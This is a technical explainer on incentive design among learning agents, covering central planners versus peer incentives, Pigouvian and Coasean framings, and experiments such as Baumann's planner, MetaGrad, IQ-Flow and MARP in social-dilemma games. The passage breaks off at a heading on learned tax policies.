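# Central planners and peer incentives among learning agents: welfare, manipulation and authority

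## What problem do both arrangements try to solve?

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is the study of programs that learn by trial and error in an environment where other programs are learning too. Each program, called a learning agent, receives a numerical reward after each action and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. When the agents work for different owners, an action that earns one agent more reward may harm the others, and groups of selfish learners often settle into behaviour that leaves all of them worse off than they could be. The settings that motivate *Adaptive Incentive Design with Multi-Agent Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2021) include several trading firms in one financial market and several recommendation systems serving the same consumers.

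Some remedies leave the agents selfish but change what they are rewarded for. A central planner can pay or fine everyone to advance some collective objective, or the agents can pay or penalise one another.

### Learning agents and Markov games

The standard formal setting is a Markov game. At each time step, the environment is in some state, such as the positions of all the agents on a map. Every agent observes all or part of the state and picks an action. Together, these actions determine, perhaps with some randomness, the next state and a separate reward for each agent. An agent's policy gives the probability of each action, given what the agent observes. The agent tries to maximise its return, which is the sum of its rewards over time, usually with later rewards counting for slightly less than earlier ones.

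Most of the agents in this literature learn by policy gradient, a method that shifts an agent's action probabilities in the direction that raises its expected reward. If $\theta$ stands for the adjustable numbers inside the policy $\pi$, the direction is

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\; Q(s,a)\right],$$

where $Q(s,a)$ is the return the agent can expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$. Roughly, the agent tries things, looks at how much reward followed each action, and makes the better-paid actions more likely. The only rewards in that formula are the agent's own. If an action ruins somebody else's return, the update is exactly the same as if it had done no harm.

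### A prisoner's dilemma

The smallest game in which this goes wrong has one state, one time step and two agents that each cooperate or defect. The first number in each cell is the reward of the agent choosing the row.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Defect** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the other agent cooperates, an agent earns 3 by cooperating and 4 by defecting. If the other agent defects, it earns 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. In either case, cooperating lowers the agent's own payoff by 1 and raises the other agent's by 3, from 0 to 3 if the other cooperates or from 1 to 4 if the other defects. Each act of cooperation therefore adds 2 to the total payoff, which is 2 when both defect, 4 when one cooperates and 6 when both do.

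Economists call that 3 an externality, the effect of one agent's action on the rewards of others. Selfish agents ignore it, including those that learn by policy gradient. If one agent cooperates with probability $p$ and the other with probability $q$, the first agent's expected reward is $1 - p + 3q$. This agent controls only $p$, and the slope with respect to $p$ is $-1$ everywhere, so it learns to cooperate less. The $3q$ may be most of what the agent earns, but it doesn't affect the direction of learning. The sum of the two rewards is $2 + 2p + 2q$, which has a slope of $+2$ in both $p$ and $q$, so each agent's learning reduces the total reward.

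In *Adaptive Mechanism Design*, Baumann, Graepel and Shawe-Taylor (2018) ran this experiment with the same payoffs. Two learners, each starting with a 25% chance of cooperating, played 4,000 episodes. Over ten training runs, the final chance of mutual cooperation averaged 0.004% and the final expected sum of rewards averaged about 2.02. The formula above gives a sum of 3 before training, so learning reduced the expected sum of rewards by about a third.

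A social dilemma is a situation like this, where each agent gains by acting selfishly but all are worse off when all do so. Baumann and colleagues use a slightly wider test for two-player games. Mutual cooperation must be better than mutual defection, being exploited, or taking turns exploiting each other. Agents must also have some reason to defect, which can be greed (exploiting a cooperator yields more than cooperating with it) or fear (defecting is safer if the other agent defects). The prisoner's dilemma has both, and in this version each is worth exactly 1, so cooperating lowers an agent's payoff by 1 whatever the other agent does. Chicken has greed without fear, while Stag Hunt has only fear, so an agent there that trusts its partner already wants to cooperate.

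The obvious fix is to give every agent the total as its reward. Baumann and colleagues point out that a planner with no limit on its payments can always do this by adding the rewards of all the other agents to each agent's own. This works in the table above, because each agent would then receive 6, 4 or 2 and would gain 2 by cooperating. It works less well in larger games, where an agent rewarded with the total can't easily tell which part of it it caused and may learn to do very little. *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) cites this "lazy agent" problem as a reason for not simply optimising the group's reward. *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2020) raises the objection that self-interested owners have no particular reason to train their agents on the group's reward. The more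 modest aim is to change the rewards just enough that selfish agents learn to cooperate.

### Who chooses the incentive, and who pays

Both arrangements have the same basic form:

**total reward = environment reward + incentive**

The environment reward is what an agent receives from the task. The incentive, which can be positive or negative, is added to it, and the agent learns from the total as it would from any other reward. In the prisoner's dilemma, the incentive for cooperating must exceed the incentive for defecting by more than 1. An incentive of $+1.5$ for cooperating or $-1.5$ for defecting meets this condition and changes the learner's slope from $-1$ to $+0.5$.

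With a central planner, a single agent or institution chooses all the incentives to serve a collective objective. For Baumann and colleagues that objective, social welfare, is the sum of the players' environment rewards. Their basic planner hands out rewards from outside the game. At 1.5 per act of cooperation, it would hand out 3 in every round of mutual cooperation to raise the agents' combined environment rewards by 4. They also model a planner that is penalized for the incentives it gives, and a "revenue-neutral" one whose incentives must sum to zero. This last condition is budget balance, which means that any reward given to one participant is taken from another. A planner can meet it in this game and still encourage cooperation by moving 1.5 from the defector to the cooperator whenever the two agents act differently, and doing nothing otherwise. A lone defector then gets 2.5 instead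 of 4 and a lone cooperator gets 1.5 instead of 0, so cooperating is the better choice whatever the other agent does. Once both cooperate, the planner transfers nothing. Learning such a rule would be harder for a planner that hasn't been given the payoff table.

With peer incentives, each agent chooses what to give the others in pursuit of its own objective. In the 2020 version by Yang and colleagues, an agent's total reward is its environment reward plus whatever all the other agents give it. The giver chooses incentives to increase its own environment reward, minus a penalty for giving. Suppose one agent offers the other 1.5 for cooperating. The recipient gives up 1 and receives 1.5, for a net gain of 0.5, while the giver gains 3 from the cooperation, for a net gain of 1.5. Any transfer between 1 and 3 leaves both better off. If each agent makes the same offer to the other, the transfers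 cancel and both end up with 3.

With peer incentives, nobody is trying to maximise total welfare. If it rises, that is because agents found it worthwhile to reward actions that help them, and an agent could also reward actions that help it but hurt a third party.

It is also less clear in the experiments than in the definition who supplies the reward. The 2020 agents are penalized for giving in the objective that trains their incentives, but they don't hand over reward they have already earned. The experimenters set the weight of this penalty. According to the appendix, it was 1 in one of their games, 0.0001 in another and zero in their repeated prisoner's dilemma. When the weight is zero, the reward a peer gives comes from outside the game, much as the basic planner's does.

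### Pigou's tax and Coase's bargain

Economists debated this gap between private and collective reward long before learning agents existed. In *The Economics of Welfare*, Pigou compared an investor's return from a resource with the return to society as a whole. Smoke from a factory chimney damages buildings and dirties a town's washing, and the factory owner pays for none of it. A lighthouse helps ships from which nobody can conveniently collect a toll. Pigou thought that a contract between two parties couldn't correct such cases, because the people who gain or suffer are not parties to it, but that the State could, by taxing harmful activities and subsidizing useful ones. In the prisoner's dilemma, a planner strictly following Pigou would pay 3 for each act of cooperation, which is its full value to the other agent. This is well above the minimum of 1, but it makes the agent's private gain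 from cooperating equal to the group's gain of 2.

Coase (1960), in *The Problem of Social Cost*, started from the observation that the affected parties could make their own contract. In his example, a cattle-raiser's third steer would destroy 3 dollars' worth of a neighbouring farmer's crops. If the cattle-raiser is liable for the damage, keeping the steer costs him 3 dollars in compensation. If he isn't liable, keeping it means turning down the farmer's offer of up to 3 dollars to get rid of it. The steer costs him 3 dollars either way, so he keeps it only if it's worth more than that. The law therefore affects who ends up richer but not the size of the herd.

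The same reasoning applies to the prisoner's dilemma. If agents are free to defect, an agent will pay the other between 1 and 3 to cooperate. If each agent has a right to the other's cooperation, a would-be defector would pay at most 1 to be released and the other would want at least 3, so they make no deal. Both rules lead to cooperation. This assumes that bargaining costs nothing, which Coase called "a very unrealistic assumption", and the limits of the argument matter a good deal once the bargainers are learning agents. Medema (2020), in *The Coase Theorem at Sixty*, notes that Coase didn't regard the bargaining result, which George Stigler later named the Coase theorem, as his article's central insight. Coase also never used the word "externality", because he thought it implied a need for state action.

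Writers on learning agents still divide the field along these lines. *The Problem of Social Cost in Multi-Agent General Reinforcement Learning* (Ng, Yang-Zhao and Cadogan-Cowper, 2025) contrasts the Pigouvian tax with Coase-inspired schemes. The tax requires an authority that knows the price of the harm fairly accurately and can make agents pay it. In the Coase-inspired schemes, agents discover the price themselves by trading a fixed number of permits. *Designing Incentives for Networked Multi-agent Systems* (Song, 2026) separates "top-down" design by a central authority from "bottom-up" cooperation among learners, though its bottom-up agents rely on reputation rather than payments.

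Peer incentives fit Coase less closely than a learned planner fits Pigou. The planner works much like a tax authority, but the 2020 peer agents don't really bargain. Each giver sets its incentives alone, there is no agreement to keep, and the recipient can't refuse.

### Two test games

The prisoner's dilemma is too simple to test much of this, because its actions are already labelled as cooperation or defection and a player always gives up the same amount of reward by cooperating. Two larger games come up often.

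Yang and colleagues introduced Escape Room in their 2020 paper. Escape Room $(n, m)$ has $n$ agents and three places: a start, a lever and a door. The door opens only if $m$ agents pull the lever, each losing 1, and any agent at the open door then gains 10. An agent loses 1 for changing place while too few others are at the lever. The episode ends when an agent gets out or after five steps.

Each agent does better if another pulls the lever, because pulling carries a penalty and only the others collect the reward. Standard policy gradient agents either stayed at the start or went to a closed door, and their collective return was negative. The highest possible total environment reward is $10(n-m) - m$, which is 9 for the $(2,1)$ game and 8 for $(3,2)$. An incentive slightly above 1 is enough to make pulling the lever worthwhile, and in the $(2,1)$ game the agent at the door could give nearly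 10 and still gain. When several agents are at the door, each does better if another gives the incentive.

The two papers score this game differently. In the 2021 planner study, Yang and colleagues subtract the incentives from the planner's score, so their optimum is about 26 in the $(5,2)$ game, where the agents' environment rewards total 28, and about 40 in the $(10,5)$ game, where they total 45. In the $(2,1)$ game, a planner's score of 8 and a peer group's score of 9 may therefore reflect the same behavior.

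In Cleanup, an environment from Hughes and colleagues, agents move around a grid and get a reward of 1 for each apple they collect. The apples grow in a field fed by a separate body of water, where waste builds up. Apples grow more slowly as waste increases, and above a certain level they don't grow at all. Each episode starts just past that level, so nobody can earn anything until somebody cleans. Cleaning earns no reward, and the resulting apples go to whoever is in the field.

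To check that this is a social dilemma, Hughes and colleagues took away some agents' ability to clean, gave the rest a small share in the group's reward so that they would cooperate, and compared the rewards of the two kinds as the number of cleaners changed. Free-riders got more reward than cleaners as long as some others cleaned, but no agent got any reward if none cleaned. Groups of five ordinary selfish learners failed to find a good collective outcome.

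The original Cleanup also has a peer penalty, a beam that reduces its user's reward by 1 and its target's by 50. Both papers by Yang and colleagues use a modified version without this beam. Agents in that version also can't turn round, so they have to walk to the river to clean it and can't do so from among the apples, which makes the dilemma harsher. The maps are small (7 by 7 cells, and 10 by 10 in the peer study), and in the successful runs described, one agent cleans while another harvests, so the apple counts can't be compared with those from the five-agent original.

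Unlike the other two games, Cleanup also has no clear figure for what an agent gives up by cooperating. An agent that cleans loses no reward directly, but it misses the apples it might have picked in the meantime. How many it misses depends on how many there are, how far away the field is and who else is standing in it. A planner or peer that wants to reward cleaning has to learn from the agents' behaviour how much reward is enough.

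## How does a central planner learn which rewards to set?

A planner that knew the payoff table of the prisoner's dilemma could calculate that cooperation needs a bonus of more than 1, but without the table it has to learn the amount. The obvious approach, treating the planner as another reinforcement learning agent with incentives as its actions and social welfare as its reward, makes it hard to tell which incentives helped. An incentive doesn't change social welfare in the round when the planner gives it, because welfare in that round depends only on how often the two agents cooperate. The incentive only affects what the agents learn from the round, and so how they behave in later ones. By then the planner has given many other incentives, and its reward doesn't separate their effects.

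Baumann and colleagues avoid this problem by having the planner choose incentives that maximise the welfare the agents will produce after their next learning step. An incentive chosen this way is a learning-aware incentive. The idea comes from LOLA (Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness), in which a player predicts how its opponent will learn and tries to shape that learning to its own advantage. Baumann and colleagues' planner also predicts how the agents will learn, but its goal is to maximise the sum of their environment rewards.

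### Looking one learning step ahead

Let $\theta_i$ stand for the policy parameters of agent $i$ and $\phi$ for the parameters that determine the planner's incentives. Let $V_i$ be the expected environment reward of agent $i$, $I_i$ the incentive it can expect, and $V = \sum_i V_i$ the social welfare. Each agent learns by taking a step of size $\eta$ in the direction that raises its own total reward:

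$$\Delta\theta_i = \eta\, \nabla_{\theta_i}\left(V_i + I_i\right).$$

The planner wants to know what welfare will be once all the agents have taken this step. For small steps, a first-order expansion gives a good approximation, which is today's welfare plus each agent's step multiplied by the slope of welfare in that direction:

$$V(\theta + \Delta\theta) \approx V(\theta) + \sum_i (\Delta\theta_i)^\top \nabla_{\theta_i} V(\theta).$$

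Now differentiate with respect to $\phi$. Today's welfare doesn't depend on $\phi$, and neither do the environment rewards inside $\Delta\theta_i$. Only the incentives do, which leaves

$$\nabla_\phi V(\theta + \Delta\theta) \approx \eta \sum_i \left(\nabla_\phi \nabla_{\theta_i} I_i\right)^\top \nabla_{\theta_i} V(\theta).$$

Each term in the sum is the product of how much a small change in the incentives would alter what agent $i$ learns next and how much that alteration would benefit the group. The planner increases an incentive when it pushes an agent in a direction that helps the group, and decreases it when it pushes the agent the other way.

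So far, the rule ignores the size of the incentives. Baumann and colleagues therefore subtract $\alpha \lVert I \rVert$ from the planner's objective, where $\lVert I \rVert$ is the length of the vector of expected incentives and $\alpha$ sets the weight of this term. Penalties count towards $\lVert I \rVert$ in the same way as rewards.

### One step in the prisoner's dilemma

Each agent in the experiments has a single parameter $\theta$, which sets its probability of cooperating at $p = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$. Suppose both agents cooperate with probability 0.25 and the planner offers each a bonus $b$ for cooperating. At that probability, a small increase in $\theta$ raises $p$ by $p(1-p) = 0.1875$ times that amount.

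The bonus changes the private advantage of cooperating from $-1$ to $b - 1$, so the agent's next update is

$$\Delta\theta = \eta \times 0.1875 \times (b - 1).$$

Social welfare rises by 2 for each unit of $p$, and hence by $2 \times 0.1875 = 0.375$ for each unit of $\theta$. The update of one agent therefore changes welfare by about

$$0.375 \times 0.1875 \times \eta\,(b-1) = 0.0703\,\eta\,(b-1).$$

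If the planner offers nothing ($b = 0$), the agent's next step reduces welfare by $0.0703\,\eta$. At $b = 1$ the agent stays where it is, and above 1 its step increases welfare. The planner's gradient is the slope of the welfare change with respect to $b$, which is $0.0703\,\eta$ for each player.

That slope is the same for every value of $b$, so a planner offering 0.1 gets a clear signal to offer more, even though 0.1 is far too little to stop the agents from learning to defect. The planner can learn this without first trying a bonus above 1 by chance.

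The slope depends on the agents, though. For general $p$ it is $2\,[p(1-p)]^2\,\eta$, which becomes very small when agents almost always take the same action. At $p = 0.01$ it is about 360 times smaller than at $p = 0.25$. With agents of this kind, a planner introduced after they have settled into defection has very little to learn from.

The cost term matters more relative to the welfare term as cooperation spreads. Baumann and colleagues set $\eta$ to 0.01 and $\alpha$ to 0.0002. When both agents cooperate with probability 0.25, the welfare part of the planner's gradient is about 0.0014 and the cost part is 0.00007, so the planner raises the bonus. When both cooperate with probability 0.95, the welfare part has dropped to 0.00009, and the cost part has grown to 0.00027 because the planner pays the bonus nearly every time. The planner then cuts the bonus.

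A planner that could set only one bonus would then risk losing the cooperation the bonus had produced. The planner in the experiments was a small neural network that could set a different incentive for each of the four outcomes, so it had an option that used less reward.

### Results in three small games

Baumann and colleagues tested the rule on the prisoner's dilemma, Chicken and Stag Hunt. The payoffs for mutual cooperation and mutual defection are the same in all three. A lone defector gets 3.5 and a lone cooperator 2 in Chicken, while in Stag Hunt they get 2 and 0. Training again lasted 4,000 episodes, and each incentive had to be between −3 and 3. The table gives the chance of mutual cooperation at the end of training, averaged over ten runs.

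| | Prisoner's dilemma | Chicken | Stag Hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| No planner | 0.004% | 3.7% | 0.004% |
| With the planner | 98.7% | 99.0% | 99.1% |
| 4,000 episodes after switching the planner off | 0.48% | 53.8% | 99.6% |
| Planner that can only redistribute | 91.4% | 98.9% | 69.2% |
| Planner that estimates values from play | 61.3% | 52.2% | 96.0% |

With the planner, the expected sum of environment rewards came within 0.04 of the maximum of 6 in every game. It rose from 2.02 to 5.98 in the prisoner's dilemma and from 2.00 to 5.96 in Stag Hunt. It rose much less in Chicken than one would expect from the cooperation rates, because agents there already reached 5.44 without a planner. Usually one agent cooperated while the other defected, which is worth 5.5 to the pair.

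The planner in the prisoner's dilemma began by rewarding cooperation. Once the agents mostly cooperated, it stopped rewarding mutual cooperation and relied on punishing defection. Defection had become rare by then, so the incentives it gave per round fell towards zero.

Whether the agents still needed the planner depended on the game. When Baumann and colleagues switched it off and let the agents play another 4,000 episodes, mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma fell to 0.48%, and the sum of rewards fell to 2.60. An agent in that game gets a higher reward by defecting if nobody punishes it. In Chicken, mutual cooperation averaged 53.8% but varied widely from run to run, with a standard deviation of 29.4 percentage points. In Stag Hunt, cooperation rose slightly to 99.6%. An agent there does best by cooperating as long as its partner does, so the planner only had to get both agents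 cooperating.

So a planner may spend little because it has moved the agents to an outcome they will maintain by themselves, or because it is maintaining the outcome with a threat it seldom has to carry out. *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium* (2023) is one theoretical study of the first case. In it, a mediator recommends actions and makes payments that vanish over time. The target has to be an equilibrium, meaning an outcome in which no agent would gain by changing only its own behavior. Mutual cooperation meets this condition in Stag Hunt but not in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma.

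### Redistribution and estimation

The revenue-neutral planner that Baumann and colleagues tested did nearly as well as the unrestricted one in Chicken (98.9%), somewhat worse in the prisoner's dilemma (91.4%) and much worse in Stag Hunt (69.2%).

Their explanation is that transfers are most useful when the two agents act differently. In Chicken, this is the only case that needs fixing, because an agent facing a defector already prefers to cooperate. In Stag Hunt, the most effective intervention would be to make mutual defection worse or mutual cooperation better for both agents, but a planner that only redistributes rewards can't do either.

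This explanation is incomplete, because redistribution is sufficient in principle. The transfer of 1.5 that works in the prisoner's dilemma would also work in Stag Hunt, where a lone cooperator would end up with 1.5 instead of the 1 it would get by defecting too. The standard deviation for Stag Hunt was 45.3 percentage points, which seven runs near 99% and three near zero would produce. The planner seems to have usually found transfers that worked but sometimes failed completely.

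A more serious weakness appeared when the planner had to estimate its gradient from observed play. In the other experiments it calculated expected rewards exactly. With estimates, mutual cooperation fell to 61.3% in the prisoner's dilemma and 52.2% in Chicken, with standard deviations of about 20 points, but stayed high in Stag Hunt at 96.0%. The planner also added much more reward per round. The average rose from 0.77 to 3.31 in the prisoner's dilemma, from 0.41 to 2.65 in Chicken and from 0.45 to 4.89 in Stag Hunt. The formula multiplies two estimated quantities, so their errors compound. Exact values are rarely available outside games as small as these, so the estimated results are a better guide to what the rule would do elsewhere.

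Baumann and colleagues also ran a prisoner's dilemma with ten players. Each player gets 3 if all cooperate and 1 if all defect, while a lone defector gets 4 and a lone cooperator gets 0, with payoffs in between for other mixtures. Cooperating still lowers a player's own reward by 1 and gives the others 3 in total, but each of the other nine now receives only a third of a point, so none of them would gain by covering the cooperator's loss alone. A planner counts the gains to all nine. The players learned to cooperate with high probability when a planner was present and to defect when there was none.

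### From one-shot games to longer ones

All of these games last for a single move. Baumann (2022), in *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence*, tried the same rule on the Coin Game, in which a red agent and a blue agent move around a 3 by 3 grid picking up red and blue coins. An agent gets 1 for taking any coin, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, the other agent loses 2. If both agents take every coin they can, their rewards average zero.

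The planner improved on zero, but not reliably. Over five runs of 250,000 episodes each, the amount of cooperation varied widely, and no run reached full cooperation. Learning took more than 100,000 episodes. Some runs ended with one agent earning far more than the other, and in one of them the worse-off agent did much worse than if both had been greedy. Baumann suggests that the planner may have been rewarding or punishing agents for picking up coins of any colour, whether or not the pickup was harmful. He describes the training process as brittle. These problems arose even though the planner had full access to the agents' actions and to the value estimates they used for learning, so they are a fair warning about the rule.

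### MetaGrad

Yang and colleagues designed MetaGrad, the planner in their 2021 study, for longer games. They treat incentive design as a two-level optimisation problem. At the upper level, the planner chooses incentive parameters $\phi$ to maximise social welfare minus the cost of the incentives. At the lower level, each agent chooses a policy to maximise its own total reward under those incentives. The planner's score depends on the policies the agents learn, which in turn depend on $\phi$.

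Solving this literally would mean fixing a set of incentives, waiting for all the agents to finish learning, measuring the welfare, changing the incentives slightly and starting again. Reinforcement learning needs far too many episodes for this to be practical. Yang and colleagues also doubt that it would be the best approach even if it were feasible. The planner only needs the agents to learn the right behavior in the end, and there is no obvious reason to find out exactly how they would respond to every intermediate set of incentives.

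MetaGrad therefore updates the incentives after every learning step, in a repeating cycle:

1. The agents play an episode under the current incentives.
2. Each agent updates its policy using the total reward it received.
3. The updated agents play a new episode.
4. The planner measures welfare in the new episode and works backwards through the agents' updates to find how different incentives would have changed it.

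The new episode then supplies the data for the agents' next update, so measuring the effect of the incentives doesn't require extra play. If $\hat\theta_i$ is the policy of agent $i$ after its update, $J$ is the planner's expected return and $\psi$ is the cost of incentives, the gradient is

$$\nabla_\phi J = \sum_i \left(\nabla_\phi \hat\theta_i\right)^\top \nabla_{\hat\theta_i} J(\hat\theta) - \nabla_\phi \psi.$$

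This has the same two factors, but MetaGrad evaluates the second one using the updated policies and fresh experience, whereas Baumann's rule extrapolates from the old ones. The difference hardly matters in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma. With a learning rate of 0.01 and no bonus, the slope of welfare changes by less than 0.1% after the agent's update. It can matter more when an agent's new behaviour takes the group into situations it hadn't reached before, such as an open door in Escape Room.

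Working backwards through the updates requires access to the agents' parameters and gradients, or good models of them.

### Escape Room and Cleanup

In Escape Room, MetaGrad could add between 0 and 2 to an agent's reward for each of the three possible moves. Over eight runs per game, it converged to the best possible scores, about 26 with five agents and about 40 with ten. In the two-agent game, Yang and colleagues found that the agent that learned to pull the lever received slightly more than 1 in most episodes, while the incentives for the agent that left by the door fell to zero. These were roughly the smallest incentives that would work. However, the range was narrow, and the experimenters had set its upper limit at 2 because they knew that anything above 1 would be enough.

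They also tried Baumann's rule on the two-agent Escape Room. It learned more slowly than MetaGrad, and they stopped the runs at 6,000 episodes because of numerical instability. They designed MetaGrad, which may be a reason to discount the comparison, but the result agrees with what Baumann found in the Coin Game.

In two-agent Cleanup, Yang and colleagues compared MetaGrad with a single policy that controlled both agents, which served as a practical upper limit. Across ten runs, MetaGrad reached high social welfare by rewarding one agent for cleaning. Here too the experimenters had narrowed the problem. The planner set one incentive for firing the cleaning beam, one for collecting apples and one for everything else, and it received a signal showing which agents had used the beam. It had to learn how much to reward cleaning, and when, but it didn't have to work out that cleaning was a separate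 category of behaviour.

### Why ordinary reinforcement learning failed

Yang and colleagues compared MetaGrad with dual-RL, a planner that learns by ordinary reinforcement learning. This planner treats the agents as part of its environment and doesn't try to predict how they will learn. It received the same amount of tuning as MetaGrad but didn't solve Escape Room. In Cleanup, its agents occasionally used the cleaning beam and then immediately competed for any apples that appeared.

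The delay described at the start of this section accounts for much of the failure. An ordinary learner reinforces actions that are followed by good results within the same episode, but incentives only take effect after the agents have updated their policies, often many times. In Escape Room, each incentive was also deducted from the planner's own score, so the only effect it could observe within an episode was a loss. To learn that an incentive was useful, the planner had to offer it and then happen to be offering it again some episodes later, when the agents improved.

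Escape Room and Cleanup make this worse because small incentives have no visible effect. If the planner gives a reward of 0.9 for pulling the lever, the agents still learn not to pull it, the door stays shut, and nothing in the outcome shows that the reward was almost large enough. MetaGrad still gets a signal because, like the planner in the worked example, it can calculate that a larger incentive would have made the agents' next update less harmful.

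The ordinary planner was still unstable when it could choose only between rewards of 0 and 1.1, even though 1.1 is enough to make an agent pull the lever. Only one of eight runs succeeded, and that run used the same random seed as the search for good training settings, so its success may have been an accident of tuning. The same kind of planner did better in a simulated economy where agents earn something at any tax rate, because it always had some feedback to learn from.

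### Making the cooperative action the selfish one

MetaGrad follows agents as they learn and nudges each learning step. *IQ-Flow* (Guresti, Vanlioglu and Ure, 2023) instead changes the rewards until the selfish choice is also the cooperative one. If this works, the planner doesn't need to predict how agents learn, because any competent selfish learner should end up cooperating.

IQ-Flow stores all the agents' experience and uses it to estimate each action's value to the group, measured by the sum of everyone's environment rewards, and its value to the agent that takes it, incentives included. For each recorded situation, IQ-Flow holds the other agents' actions fixed and checks whether the same action has the highest value under both estimates. If not, it adjusts the incentives to make the action estimated to be best for the group more valuable to the agent. Otherwise, it leaves the incentives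 alone. IQ-Flow still differentiates through a learning step, but the step updates its own value estimator, so it needs no access to the agents' parameters or learning rules.

In repeated versions of the prisoner's dilemma, Chicken and Stag Hunt, IQ-Flow removed both greed and fear from the estimated payoffs. In Escape Room, it scored 28 with five agents and 45 with ten. MetaGrad's scores of 26 and 40 reflect the same outcomes, but with incentives subtracted.

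They were also unable to reproduce MetaGrad's result with ten agents. In their implementation, MetaGrad solved the five-agent game, but with ten agents it did about as badly as agents that received no incentives. This single failed attempt may only reflect a difference in settings, but it leaves the original experiments as the only support for the ten-agent result. It also fits the general impression that these planners are sensitive to their setup.

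In two-player Cleanup, MetaGrad came close to the score of agents that share all their rewards, and IQ-Flow matched that score in its good runs. MetaGrad gave the cleaner about as much reward as IQ-Flow did, but it also rewarded the apple picker, which needed no incentive. Late in IQ-Flow's training, the agents' behaviour drifted away from what the planner had learned about, and performance became erratic. Guresti and colleagues dealt with this by resetting the agents to a blank state every 1,000 episodes. This is easy in a simulation, but a planner can't reset agents that belong to somebody else.

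Their most useful test was to train the planner, freeze it and then let new agents learn under its incentives. The new agents learned much faster than agents that shared their rewards, and reached a higher score. This is better evidence that the planner had found good incentives than a result in which the planner and the agents keep adapting to each other. *Principal-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses a similar check in a version of the Coin Game. It first trains a principal that pays agents under contracts to maximise the sum of their rewards, then trains independent agents from scratch to test whether the contracts still work.

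### Planners with proofs

None of the methods above is guaranteed to find the best incentives. Several papers from 2026 provide guarantees, but for more restricted problems.

Vasileiou, Zhang and Zhang (2026) show in *Incentive Design without Hypergradients* that a planner can sometimes set incentives without a model of how agents respond. Their planner observes what the agents do, calculates how social cost would change if each agent did slightly more or less, and adjusts each agent's charge or subsidy accordingly. This amounts to keeping the factor in Baumann's formula for what a change in behaviour is worth to the group and dropping the factor for how incentives change learning. The method works because, under their assumptions, raising the charge on an activity always moves the agents' joint behaviour in a direction that responds to the charge. They prove that incentives and behaviour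 converge to the social optimum if the planner adjusts more slowly than the agents learn.

The assumptions exclude the games in this section. They require exactly one equilibrium for each set of incentives, but Stag Hunt has two before any incentives are added. They also require the best outcome to lie strictly inside the range of possible behaviour, but in the prisoner's dilemma it lies at the edge, where both agents are certain to cooperate. The method better suits quantities that vary smoothly, such as electricity use.

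*Incentive Design for Multi-Agent Systems* (Wei, Han and Fu, 2026) allows longer decision problems with several equally good policies. Wei, Han and Fu prove that their algorithm converges to a stationary point, where no small change to the incentives helps, though a better solution may exist further away. In their model, a leader gives incentives to a group of followers whose joint behaviour affects the leader, but the followers don't affect one another's states or rewards. This removes the externality between agents, so the result doesn't carry over to social dilemmas.

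*Adaptive Incentive Design for Linear-Quadratic Dynamic Games* (2026) covers agents that share an environment, but only when the environment changes linearly and the costs are quadratic. The planner revises its incentives between rounds, called seasons, based on the agents' behaviour it has observed so far.

Thoma, Piliouras and Marris (2026), in *Deep Incentive Design with Differentiable Equilibrium Blocks*, give up guarantees to cover a wider range of games. They skip the agents' learning process and use a pretrained neural network to predict the equilibrium of any game up to a certain size. A second network, trained by differentiating through the predicted equilibrium, proposes changes to the game. For each type of task, one trained network handles games with two to sixteen actions per player, whereas MetaGrad has to learn afresh for each game. The method relies on agents reaching the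 predicted equilibrium. Thoma and colleagues tested it on contracts, machine scheduling and recovering payoffs from behaviour, all in games where players move once.

All of these planners can adjust their incentives over many rounds or in simulation. *Learning to Steer Markovian Agents under Model Uncertainty* (2024) considers a harder case, in which the planner has only one run with agents whose learning rule it doesn't know, so it has to work out how they learn while steering them.

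### Learning rewards from whole episodes

*Why Study Emergent Behavior When You Can Regulate It?* (Caftory, Zemach and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem of delayed effects by controlling the whole reward. In its method, MARP (Multi-Agent Reward Prediction), agents learn only from a reward that a shared neural network predicts for each observation and action, rather than from their environment reward plus an incentive.

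The network learns from comparisons between complete episodes. A fixed formula scores each episode on some social measure, such as the total reward collected, and the higher-scoring episode of a pair wins. If $s_x$ is the sum of the predicted rewards in episode $x$, the network's estimate of the chance that $x$ beats $y$ is

$$P(x \succ y) = \frac{e^{s_x}}{e^{s_x} + e^{s_y}}.$$

Training adjusts the predicted rewards until these chances agree with the actual winners. Actions that are common in good episodes and rare in bad ones end up with higher rewards. The network compares the combined experience of all the agents in one variant, and individual agents' experiences, each labelled with the result of its whole episode, in the other.

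Caftory and colleagues tested MARP with five agents in Harvest, a game in which apples grow back faster when other apples are nearby. Agents that pick too many destroy the supply, and they can also temporarily remove one another from the map. Agents trained on their own apple counts with PPO, a common policy gradient method, depleted the apples and never recovered. Under both variants of MARP, they moved to stable, cooperative harvesting. The network trained on combined experience learned to give less reward for eating an isolated apple than for eating one surrounded by others, although it had no built-in information about how apples grow. The network trained on individual experiences did not make this distinction.

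Changing the objective only requires changing the formula that scores episodes and retraining the network. When Caftory and colleagues scored episodes by total reward alone, equality between agents fell steadily under the individual variant. When they multiplied total reward by a measure of equality, both variants ended with high equality and no loss of total reward.

The baseline makes the improvement look somewhat larger than it is. Agents trained on their own apple counts with an older method, deep Q-learning, eventually learned restraint in the same game, though they needed many more training steps. Part of the failure that MARP corrects therefore seems to come from PPO. The results also cover only one environment and five runs, with similar agents and an error-free scoring formula, and Caftory and colleagues present the method as a proof of concept.

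MARP also solves an easier problem than MetaGrad or IQ-Flow. Those planners have to find an incentive large enough to outweigh what an agent gains by acting selfishly, while MARP removes the selfish reward altogether. This is only possible for someone who can choose the reward every agent is trained on.

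## What have learned tax policies achieved in simulated economies?

A government can change how much of their income its citizens keep, but it can't choose what they want. In *The AI Economist*, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021) trained a planner to set income tax rates in a small simulated economy called Gather-Trade-Build. Later work on learned taxes has mostly reused their economy, their tax formula or the tax schedules they used for comparison.

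### The Gather-Trade-Build economy

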